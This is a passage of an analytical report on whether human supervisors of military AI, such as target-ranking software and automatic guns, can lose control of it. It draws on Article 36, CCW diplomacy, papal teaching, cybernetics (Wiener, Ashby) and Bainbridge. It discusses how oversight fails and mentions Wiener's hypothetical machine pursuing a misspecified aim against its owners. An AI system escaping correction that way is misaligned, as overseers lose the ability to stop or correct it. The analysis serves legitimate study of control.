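# Whether humans can lose control of the military machines they supervise, and what this means for the technocratic paradigm

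## What is a human supervisor of military AI, and what is the technocratic paradigm?

Armed forces use software and weapons that find targets, rank them and in some cases attack them. A human supervisor is someone whose job is to watch an automated system and to approve, correct or stop what it does. Governments rely heavily on supervisors when they promise that people will stay in charge of war. This promise assumes that whoever has the authority to stop a machine also controls it. Control is the ability to bring the machine's behaviour into line with one's own aims, which a supervisor could lack even with full authority to stop the machine.

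How worrying this is depends partly on what one expects from technology. The technocratic paradigm is the view that war's problems, even the moral ones, are technical and that better technology will solve them. Someone who holds it will see an unreliable supervisor as another problem for engineers to fix. Two popes, a writer on military ethics and a pair of defence analysts have all attacked this view, or something close to it, from different starting points.

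### Two machines and the people who watch them

Many navies fit their warships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond, the gun has an automatic mode in which it finds, tracks and fires at the missile without human approval. This makes it an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The crew choose when to switch the automatic mode on, and they can switch it off. According to *Killer Robots* (2013), a briefing by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, the case for the lawfulness of such guns rests on the operator understanding what the sensors respond to and controlling where and for how long they run. The supervisor of a Phalanx therefore mostly monitors the surroundings, judging whether anything fast and inbound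 there would be a missile or whether an airliner could enter the area.

Few people object to this arrangement. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, proposed looking more closely at Phalanx and at Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, to learn why such automatic weapons had caused so little alarm. Part of the reason may be that these systems defend a ship or a fixed place against specific threats and do not go out looking for targets.

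A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person. Israeli forces have used AI-enabled targeting in Gaza, and *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how this general kind of modern targeting works. Sensors collect observations, and software turns them into a digital picture of the enemy, which it uses to produce a prioritized list of targets. The supervisor is the analyst or officer who reviews an entry on the list and accepts or rejects it. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that the entry arrives without most of its context and no longer shows how the system first detected the target.

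Lukas Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, thinks the software that advises is a more immediate risk than the gun. If a system predicts an imminent attack with high confidence, Filler argues, leaders may feel that the technology has compelled them to strike, even though they chose to. The forecast also reduces several possible futures to one number that looks objective, so the uncertainty that has often held commanders back seems to disappear.

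Soldiers and engineers sort these arrangements by the person's place in "the loop", the sequence from spotting a target to attacking it. A person is in the loop when the machine needs their approval for each action. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself but the person watches and can override it. When nobody can intervene after launch, the person is off the loop (many writers say "out of"). The officer with the target list is in the loop, and the Phalanx crew are on it. Off-the-loop weapons are rarer. UNIDIR gives two examples of deployed weapons that need no human approval for the specific target: Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for a target, and sea mines that release a torpedo. Whoever launches such a weapon is off the loop once it is beyond contact. The analyst Paul Scharre, whom UNIDIR cites, asked why so few countries had bought weapons like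 these when the technology was fairly easy to get.

These terms describe a person's place in the decision process, but not how effectively the person can act from it. An officer who approves every target by reflex is in the loop, while a careful commander who spent a week setting a weapon's limits but is asleep when it fires is off the loop. It isn't obvious that the officer has more control than the commander.

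### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Dissatisfaction with that sort of vagueness produced a new term in 2013. In March of that year Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 compared the assurance with a doctrine note that the same ministry had issued in 2011 and found the two hard to square. The note began with an unmanned aircraft that searches an area, finds a likely target and reports to a supervisor, who then authorises an attack. From there, its authors wrote, it would be "only a small technical step" to an aircraft that fires on the strength of its own sensors. They thought this would be entirely legal, provided someone could show that the controlling system assessed necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality properly. (Distinction is the duty to tell fighters from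 civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive next to the military advantage.)

A minister's promise of human control meant little if the ministry's own doctrine left room for that aircraft. So Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and set out some of the requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the context of the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act, and the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Setting some parameters for the mission is not enough, since someone always does that. One approval also cannot cover a series of attacks when each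 needs its own timely assessment of the target and its surroundings. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said more plainly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

The idea got its fullest early statement in a paper for diplomats by Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, derive the requirement from two premises:

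1. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense.

The first premise rules out very little, because almost every weapon has a human somewhere behind it. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, that a person can be in the loop, with a finger on the button, and not be in control at all.

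Neither premise establishes how much control is enough, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge. They use "meaningful" mainly as a placeholder for a definition that governments still have to agree on. They do propose some conditions for it. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting in which it will run. People should be able to intervene in time, and some of them should be accountable. These conditions apply to design and training, the attack itself and accountability afterwards. During the fighting, control must be exercised at the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement, so a general who approves a campaign does not thereby control each attack in it.

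They concede that where a system runs faster than people can follow, the timely intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". They also accept that a user's confidence in the information may depend on other systems. But then a supervisor could nominally satisfy the list while a second machine supplies the information and a third intervenes, and it is hard to see why the second premise wouldn't also apply to those machines.

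UNIDIR also pointed out that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a weapon, another control over its critical functions and a third control over each strike. Some held that good design and reliable behaviour already amount to human control, even if nobody approves each decision. Scharre had observed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards discussed at the UN. The standards may have been too strict, or militaries may have had less control than they supposed.

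### Why UN texts use a different phrase

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group works on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises during the talks. The July 2024 version contained the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36 (2024) treated as another way of saying meaningful human control. By early 2025 "control" had replaced "involvement", and Article 36 (2025) read the new phrase as a route to rules on meaningful control. Later that year the chair reversed the nouns, and paragraph 6 of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* reads "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

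The wording looks like a compromise between the United States, whose 2012 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than control, and the many other governments that wanted control. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary, so a gun on the open sea and a drone over a city need not meet the same test. Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the Red Cross were among those who backed the phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil-society record of the talks, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred it to include "meaningful". The phrase did not win over the United States, whose delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The Lieber Institute's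 *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that China has kept the older term and holds that these weapons must stay under meaningful human control.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two phrases as nearly equivalent and puts more weight on the substance. That seems right for "meaningful" and "context-appropriate", but the choice between "judgement" and "control" matters because a supervisor can have one without the other. A supervisor might correctly judge that the machine has picked the wrong target but have no time to stop it, or be able to stop it at any moment but not know when to. A text that requires both judgement and control therefore sets a higher standard than one that uses only the word either side prefers.

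### The technocratic paradigm in Catholic thought

Article 36 also objected to a passage in the 2011 doctrine note where the ministry wrote that distinction and proportionality would be difficult problems "for a machine to solve". The ministry thought a solution would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which would probably exist in less than fifteen years, or by about now. Article 36 replied that these rules don't have solutions of that kind. Nobody can state in advance when civilian deaths outweigh military advantage. A person has to make a moral judgement each time, and in Article 36's view the law gets its authority from people who could break it and choose to comply. Even if that last claim is wrong, the ministry was treating a moral question as an unsolved technical one.

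The best-known name for that habit of mind, the technocratic paradigm, comes from Catholic teaching. The thinking behind it goes back to Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and philosopher. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), published when two world wars and the first atomic bombs were still recent memories, Guardini argued that human power had outgrown the human ability to govern it. Robert Gascoigne, in *Pope Francis’ Critique of the ‘Technocratic Paradigm’*, puts Guardini first among the influences on Pope Francis's treatment of the subject.

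Francis (2015) builds a central passage of *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (a letter of high-ranking papal teaching) mainly about the environment, out of Guardini's sentences. He argues that people tend to believe every increase in power is progress, yet nobody has trained them to use power well, because responsibility, values and conscience have not grown along with technology. They also stop treating the use of power as a free choice for which someone must answer, and instead judge it by supposed necessity, such as what is useful or what security seems to demand. This last point is the most relevant to weapons. Filler describes the pressure on American planners who fear that China will use AI to act faster than people can react. Speed then seems necessary for survival, and armed forces are tempted to field systems before they understand the systems' limits. Commanders in that position don't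 experience the decision as a choice, although it is one.

Francis has weapons in mind too, though they are not the main subject. The examples of dangerous power include the nuclear bombs of 1945, the technology that totalitarian regimes used to kill millions, and the growing arsenals of modern war. Francis writes that people stand exposed before their own power, "lacking the wherewithal to control it". The technocratic paradigm pictures a person who uses logical and rational procedures to gain control over an external object, and it extends this method from the laboratory to the whole of life. Francis doesn't quite spell out how odd it is that a programme for getting control over things should, on this account, result in a power that nobody controls. But the control Francis finds missing is the self-restraint of the people who hold the power, which is different from their mastery of objects.

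*Laudato Si'* is less clear about whether people could still regain control. In one paragraph, Francis says that using technology as a mere instrument is now inconceivable, and that people can hardly use it without being dominated by its internal logic. A few paragraphs later, he says people have the freedom to limit and direct technology, and gives examples such as cooperatives of small producers that adopt less polluting methods. He also expresses gratitude for medicine and engineering, and says that nobody is proposing a return to the Stone Age. Francis therefore describes a widening gap between power and control, but not a complete loss of control.

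Francis (2023), in *Laudate Deum*, a short follow-up on the climate, summarises the paradigm as the belief that "reality, goodness and truth automatically flow from technological and economic power". The new element is artificial intelligence. Francis sees the latest technologies as starting from the idea of a human being without limits, whose abilities technology can extend indefinitely, and says that in this way the paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself". He again uses the atomic bomb as an example of an advance that people admired until they saw what it did. This is a moral diagnosis, and it doesn't describe how any particular weapon works or fails. Both letters give few cases that someone who doubts the diagnosis could dispute.

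Leo XIV applied the idea directly to military AI. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated 15 May 2026 and deals with the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. His starkest sentence about weapons is in the speech that introduced it ten days later, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), where he spoke of troubling voices about increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". That comes close to the idea of a complete loss of control. But Leo was passing on what others had said and named no weapon, army or informant, so the sentence is evidence of how seriously people around the Vatican take the fear, but not that control has actually been lost.

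The encyclical sets three conditions for the use of AI in war, according to *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026), a sympathetic account by a consultant to the Holy See's mission at the UN. Responsibility must be traceable to human beings and must not disappear into "the machine". Force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". And countries must build a shared framework to restrain the arms race in AI. The sentence containing the second condition, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), also forbids handing the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". Leo's requirement that control be "self-aware" is much the same as Roff and Moyes's second premise, that a person must know what they are doing when they press the button. His ban on "opaque" processes covers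 target lists as well as autonomous weapons, since an officer can sign off on a recommendation whose grounds nobody can inspect.

According to Cusimano Love, Leo also writes that building a more moral AI, the technocrat's most natural reply, is not enough if a few people determine its morality. Elsewhere in the encyclical, he writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. His remedy is to "disarm" AI, which includes "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern" but not rejecting the technology.

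### The secular version

People who are not Catholic, or not religious at all, can also object to this way of thinking. Filler's chapter, which comes from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an institute of the US Defense Department, opens by describing two errors: fear of runaway machines, and a "technocratic confidence that war can be reduced to an optimization problem", to be solved with faster processing and better data.

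Filler argues against the second error by distinguishing a system that works from a decision that is right. For example, an algorithm might learn in cities which kinds of behaviour are hostile, and an army might then use it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary civilian life. It would reliably flag farmers as threats. The machine would have met its specification, and the failure would belong to the person who relied on its certificate. Similarly, Filler argues that a log can show how a system reached its output, but no one can hold a log responsible for a death. Some advocates argue that machines will obey the laws of war more consistently than frightened or vengeful soldiers. Filler replies that acting consistently is not the same as acting morally, and that a machine that feels no urge for revenge cannot recognise mercy either.

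Filler does not oppose military AI, however, and holds that a commander who rejects a tool that would have spared civilians, just to avoid guilt, is still guilty. Filler attributes any gap in accountability to institutions that chose it or were careless, not to the technology. In the supporting example, a navy captain loses command after the ship negligently collides with another while the captain is asleep. The example illustrates responsibility well, but it also shows that people can be responsible for what they do not control, because the sleeping captain was not steering. Even if Filler is right that somebody is always to blame, it does not follow that anybody could have prevented the harm.

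Unlike Filler, who argues from ethics, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue from history. They criticise a model of war "ultimately premised on being entirely calculable", and trace it to a time before computers, when the airpower enthusiasts of the 1920s hoped to defeat an enemy by systematically bombing its industry. In the Vietnam War, the United States scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their signals, hoping to find and attack North Vietnamese supply lines. The project was expensive, mildly successful at best, and easy for the other side to fool. The belief that war could be calculated survived this failure, and precision weapons went from 8 per cent of American fires in the 1991 Gulf War to 29 per cent of NATO's in Kosovo and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003. Yet the precision strikes meant to kill Iraq's senior leaders that year missed them and killed more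 than a hundred civilian bystanders.

On this account, armies went wrong when they came to fight a digital picture of the enemy, which contains whatever sensors can measure but leaves out why the enemy fights. When the United States and its allies sent "Human Terrain Teams" into Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge, the targeting process had little use for what the teams learned and, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde suggest, largely set it aside. They borrow a distinction between efficiency, which is doing a task with less time and labour, and efficacy, which is achieving the aims of the war. An army can become more efficient without getting any closer to those aims.

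The history is suggestive, but they conclude somewhat more from it than it supports. Wars end badly for many reasons, and the Taliban's return to power shows only that targeting software wasn't enough, not that it failed. They also don't compare these campaigns with similar ones fought without precision weapons. They are more convincing on the narrower point that an army can get steadily better at hitting the targets on its list without learning whether the list is any good.

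These writers do not all mean the same thing by "technocratic paradigm". Francis's version covers markets, farming and the climate, and it rests on a Christian account of what human beings are. From here on, this report uses the term in a secular, military sense, for the view that the problems of war, including moral ones, are technical problems for better technology to solve. Readers can ask whether that view is true without sharing Guardini's theology. They can also think that targeting software makes strikes more accurate without holding the view. The paradigm adds the conclusion that a strike's accuracy settles, or will one day settle, whether the strike is right.

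"Technocratic" is mostly a critics' word that few people apply to themselves. Francis and Filler use it to describe others, as Barrett-Taylor and Wilde do with their preferred term, "techno-centric". Such a label makes it easy to attack a position nobody holds, so the best evidence for the view is what its supposed holders write when they are not under attack. The British doctrine note of 2011 is about as good as such evidence gets. It treats lawful autonomous attack as a matter of expensive testing and sufficiently capable software, but also states that distinction and proportionality involve ambiguities that need sophisticated judgement. The note seems to reflect both an awareness of this difficulty and a belief that engineers would eventually overcome it.

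## What would it mean to lose control of a machine one still supervises?

In armed forces, "control" often means authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a military definition of control as "the authority exercised by a commander" over some of the activities of other units. Under that definition, supervisors cannot lose control of a machine while they still have the job of supervising it. To engineers, however, a heating system controls the temperature of a room only if it can keep the room warm.

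A driving instructor whose car has a working second brake pedal has both the authority and the ability to stop the car. During a good lesson the instructor never uses this control but still has it, because they would have braked if a child had run into the road. If a mechanic then disconnects the pedal overnight, the instructor will keep the authority but lose the ability, even though the next good lesson will look exactly the same.

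Whether someone can control a machine depends on what would happen in cases that may never come up. If an officer approves five hundred sound recommendations in a row, nobody can tell from the approvals alone whether the officer would have rejected a bad one.

It can also be hard to say whether a person lacks the ability or merely doesn't use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If engineers set a powerful heater never to run at full strength, the room will get cold in a blizzard, and for the purpose of control, the unused power might as well not exist. An officer who could reject a target but never would, perhaps because the list is nearly always right, is in a similar position. The strike goes ahead whether the officer can't reject the target or never would, although the difference matters a lot for deciding whether to blame the officer.

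### How much control, and for how long

Chin and colleagues complain that most writing about losing control of AI never defines control. They define people as being in control when they can set goals and reliably reach them, counting only goals that are plausibly within reach and wouldn't come about anyway. To do this, people must be able to set and revise goals; they need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; they need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way; and the goals of their subordinates and subsystems must fit well enough with their own. When any of these fails, they lose some control.

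This definition is about people's goals and not directly about the machine's behaviour, so people can lose control to AI without the AI gaining any. For example, a missile defence that can stop any single missile may fail against a thousand at once, without the missiles gaining control. The definition also doesn't require a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. Chin and colleagues think that AI far below that level can cause people to lose some control, and that this has long been possible.

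The definition is very broad, though. Their examples of lost control include a meal that both a chef and an assistant have salted. If that counts, loss of control is common and often harmless, as they accept. Anyone worried about weapons therefore has to specify how much control the supervisor loses and for how long.

Most losses of control are partial. Chin and colleagues point out that the *Titanic* would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, so the crew could have lost control of those four and still brought the passengers to New York, but the fifth sank the ship. They conclude that control is always relative to who is supposed to have it and at what level. An officer at a screen may have no control over one attack while a general can still ground the whole fleet, in which case the army has lost only part of its control.

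A supervisor has completely lost control of a machine when nothing they can do makes its behaviour respond to human aims. This can happen even with a working stop button, if the supervisor can only press it too late or will never have a reason to press it. A supervisor who has a reason and presses it in time still has some control, even if stopping the machine is all they can do.

Chin and colleagues cite earlier work by Stix and colleagues that treats the severity of a loss of control and how long it lasts as separate scales. A jammed radio link could remove all of a supervisor's control for ten minutes, while a forgotten skill could remove a little of it permanently. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck driver who skids on a wet road, recovers and arrives safely. With weapons, a supervisor may regain full control before the next attack but cannot undo the deaths caused by the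 last one.

Some writers argue that people could lose control completely and permanently, but they usually have much more capable machines in mind. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable". Software that ranks targets lies somewhere between the two, so his argument doesn't settle whether the people who supervise it can lose control. That needs a separate argument, which doesn't require the machine to be intelligent.

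### A simple control loop

Suppose a drone patrols near a border and its supervisor wants it to stay 10 kilometres away. Let *r* be the distance the supervisor wants, *y* the distance the drone actually keeps, and *y′* the distance shown on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor sends a correction of *k*(*r* − *y′*), where *k* is the strength of the supervisor's control, measured by how far the drone moves for each kilometre of error the supervisor sees.

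If the drone is at 6 kilometres and the screen is accurate, a *k* of 1 gives a correction of 4 kilometres, which moves the drone to 10. If *k* is a half, the drone moves to 8, then 9, then 9.5, and keeps getting closer to 10. The supervisor has control in both cases, but can lose it entirely in four quite different ways.

**The lever doesn't work.** If *k* is 0, the drone stays at 6 kilometres however large a correction the supervisor attempts. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a ship with a stuck rudder. Chin and colleagues mention the racing driver Ayrton Senna, who could not steer after his steering column fractured in 1994. The supervisor can't correct the error but will probably notice it, because it stays on the screen.

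**The report has nothing to do with what happens.** Here the controls work, but the supervisor doesn't know which way to adjust them. If the drone should be at 10 kilometres and the screen shows 13 when it is at 6, the supervisor will "correct" it to 3. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared this condition to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because the body sends no information about its own position. Supervisors can often detect such a fault because the numbers on the screen do not respond sensibly to their corrections. A screen stuck at 10 would look fine for a while, but the supervisor could expose the fault by asking for 12.

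**The correction comes too late.** Wiener's example is a driver who sees the danger and brakes, but only after the car has hit the wall. Ashby points out that the simplest kind of regulation assumes the regulator finishes acting before the outcome begins, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike. Delay can also make the drone oscillate. If the screen is always one step out of date and *k* is 1, the drone goes from 6 kilometres to 10, overshoots to 14, swings back to 6, and repeats the cycle forever, although the supervisor responds correctly to every reading. How much a delay matters depends on what the supervisor is trying to control, since someone who is too late to stop one attack may still be in time to change the next.

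**The supervisor copies the aim from the report.** Suppose the drone flies 2 kilometres from the border, the screen shows 2, and the supervisor has come to believe that 2 is the right distance because the system normally keeps to it. Then *r* equals *y′*, and the correction is *k* × 0, which is zero whatever the value of *k*. The supervisor will never correct the drone, even if the screen is accurate, the lever works and there is plenty of time. This could happen if supervisors learn what a correct output looks like from examples supplied by the machine or the data behind it.

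A copied aim has the same effect on the drone as a dead lever, because no correction reaches it. But with a dead lever, the supervisor sees an error that won't go away. A copied aim is the only one of the four failures that always looks like perfect control, because the supervisor sees no error wherever the drone flies.

### When the supervisor copies only part of the aim

Few people would copy an aim entirely. More plausibly, a supervisor would start with an independent view and let it drift towards whatever the machine does. If the supervisor copies a share *a* of the aim from the screen, the working aim is (1 − *a*)*r* + *ay′*. The correction is *k* times the difference between this aim and *y′*, which is *k*(1 − *a*)(*r* − *y′*). Copying part of the aim therefore reduces the correction exactly as weakening the lever would, and copying half of it halves the correction.

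This matters most when something keeps pushing the machine off course. Say that the wind blows the drone 1 kilometre towards the border at every step, while the screen is accurate, *k* is 1 and the original aim is still 10 kilometres. The drone settles where the correction just balances the wind:

| Share of the aim copied | Where the drone settles | Error the supervisor sees | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
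| None | 9 km from the border | 1 km | 1 km |
| Half | 8 km from the border | 1 km | 2 km |
| Nine-tenths | On the border | 1 km | 10 km |
| All | Nowhere, it keeps drifting | 0 km | Grows without limit |

In the first three rows, the supervisor sees the same error of 1 kilometre, although the true error is ten times larger in the third row than in the first. In the third row, the supervisor thinks the drone should be 1 kilometre from the border, sees it at the border, and keeps making small corrections that feel like careful work. Control declines gradually and disappears only when the supervisor has completely adopted the machine's aim.

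This seems to make a complete loss of control easier to overlook, because the visible error doesn't grow along the way, but also harder to reach. Even a small part of the original aim is enough to stop the drone's drift at some point, and real supervisors have other sources of information. If the drone crosses the border, for example, the neighbouring country will probably complain. A standard that doesn't come from the machine can restore control quite quickly if it reaches the supervisor and the supervisor believes it.

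The model is also too simple because its aim can be stated as a number. A supervisor can write down "10 kilometres" and check it next month, but no such figure exists for proportionality, so a change in that aim would be much harder to notice.

Theories of control have often left out the possibility that a supervisor's goals come from the machine. Ashby states that his whole book assumes that "outside considerations" have already fixed the goal, and that people must know what they want before they can even discuss regulation. That is reasonable when the goal is a warm incubator, but his theory doesn't account for a goal that comes from the thing being regulated. Chin and colleagues do better because they count setting goals as part of control and exclude goals that would come about anyway. People do not control the sunrise just because they want the sun to rise and it does. For the same reason,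 a supervisor who wants whatever the machine does is not in control, despite always getting it.

### How much can a yes-or-no answer control?

Many supervisors can only approve or reject, with no way to make finer adjustments. According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, having so few options limits what they can do.

Ashby explains it with a game. One player, *D* for disturbance, picks a row in a table. The other, *R* for regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. *R* wants the outcome to vary as little as possible. Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no letter appears twice in the same column. Each letter then appears at most three times, so it can be the outcome for at most three of the nine rows. However well *R* plays, the nine rows will produce at least three different outcomes.

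With more columns, *R* could do better. In general, the number of outcomes cannot be lower than the number of rows divided by the number of columns. Ashby usually counts in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

*V* stands for variety, the number of possibilities measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit, and a choice among four carries 2. A regulator needs varied responses to keep outcomes steady in a varied world. It also needs information, since a response that doesn't depend on the disturbance cannot cancel it. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

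One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general intelligence for eight hours a day, at 60 letters a minute and 2 bits per letter. The general therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, but the enemy's manoeuvres have a variety of 10 million, so the general cannot respond to everything the enemy might do. The general's own orders carry even less, 360,000 bits a day.

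Someone who can only approve or reject has a far narrower channel. Each decision carries at most 1 bit, and it carries that much only if approval and rejection are equally likely. If the supervisor rejects 1 case in 100, most decisions are easy to predict and carry little information. The standard formula gives the average:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per case

If the software chooses each target from a thousand equally likely candidates, each choice carries about 10 bits of information, and the supervisor seems to contribute almost nothing by comparison.

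The supervisor can still have substantial control through the veto. Ashby's inequality depends on the condition that no column contains the same outcome twice, and a veto breaks that condition. Rejecting a target leads to the same outcome, no attack, whichever target the software proposes. A supervisor who rejected everything would supply no information and still prevent every strike. Ashby allows for this with an extra term for variety that disappears without help from the regulator's choices. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that a popular version of the law omits this term and is false in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

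The number of bits also does not measure how well the supervisor chooses which targets to reject, though a single rejection can prevent a massacre if it is the right one. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 proposed targets are wrong. One supervisor rejects exactly those 100. Another rejects every hundredth entry on the list without looking, and would on average catch only one of the mistakes. Both reject at the same rate, so someone who only counted rejections would calculate the same 0.08 bits for each. But the first has used the veto as well as possible, while the second has achieved almost nothing.

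The calculation is still useful as an upper limit. If 10 targets in 100 are wrong and the supervisor rejects only 1 in 100, at least 9 of those 10 mistakes will get through, even if the supervisor's judgement is excellent. A veto also doesn't indicate which target would have been better. Vetoes may be enough to prevent wrongful attacks, but they give the supervisor much less influence over the campaign's direction, because the software still generates the proposals.

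People who study Ashby's law disagree about its value. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it "a limited tautology" that could cause designers to miss good options, while the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls it a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences". These judgements are closer than they sound, since Ashby himself wrote that the law does not depend on experiment and is hardly worth stating in simple cases. The law can show that a supervisor has too few options for a particular task, but it cannot show that a supervisor has lost control just because they have few options.

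### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener, who taught at MIT and had named cybernetics, argued in a December 1959 lecture that people might be unable to correct their machines in time. *Science* published the lecture the following May. He wanted to refute the common assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

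Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of working and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but he worried that they would need much longer to understand it than it needed to act, so their criticism would be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". For example, a bottle factory that runs for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

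Wiener also applied the argument to nuclear war. He thought that armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to push the button. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because real nuclear wars would kill off humanity before they provided enough examples. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. He wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

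Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, except when it malfunctions, puts out nothing that people haven't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" according to the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or denying that people have free will.

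Samuel was right that the danger does not require a machine with a will of its own, and nothing in the drone example requires one. He also had a good answer to Wiener's use of the checkers program. The program was built to win, so a programmer who loses to it has got what they wanted, and can still switch it off or rewrite it. The defeat therefore isn't evidence of lost control, and Wiener was too quick to infer that a machine that surprises its maker has escaped its maker's control.

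But Samuel's reply mostly addresses where a machine's behaviour comes from, while control depends on whether people can change that behaviour in time. A person can write every rule of a program without knowing everything those rules will lead to, just as someone can accept the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems. The "subsidiary intentions" are the part that worried Wiener, since the programmer may not discover them until the machine has acted. Samuel's argument is weaker still for modern machine learning, where people specify how the system learns but don't write most of the rules it ends up following.

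Wiener was right that the power to stop a machine is of little use without the information and time to use it, but he overstated the importance of speed. The Phalanx gun reacts much faster than its crew, but a crew that chooses carefully where and when to switch it on can have a good deal of control over what it shoots. Supervisors who have to intervene during the action can't keep up with such a machine, but its speed matters less if they can set suitable limits beforehand.

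Wiener also assumed that people would keep their own purposes. In his war game, the machine has the wrong aim, but its owners still know that they want their country to survive, and would object if they saw what was coming. Someone who had learned what counts as winning from the same war games might approve the machine's plan. Wiener came closer to this problem in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. When asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

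Samuel might have accepted that diagnosis. In draft comments on one of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and accused people who shared Wiener's earlier view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Supervisors who stop thinking for themselves may well be at fault, but they have still lost control.

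## How do a supervisor's attention, skill and time run out?

Even conscientious supervisors can lose control because of how their job is arranged, a cause distinct from the intellectual laziness Wiener blamed and the human failings Samuel blamed. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It mainly covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where a computer runs the process while a person watches it and takes over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge reports no new experiment in the five-page paper, but reasons from other researchers' findings on skill, memory and attention.

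### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers may automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in running it. Designers also leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often with little thought about how anyone would do them. In practice, operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

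Taking over requires skills that watching doesn't exercise. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and swing above and below that level. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. They then have to wait to see what each adjustment does, and can't easily tell whether a bad result comes from a fault in the process or from their own correction. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal.

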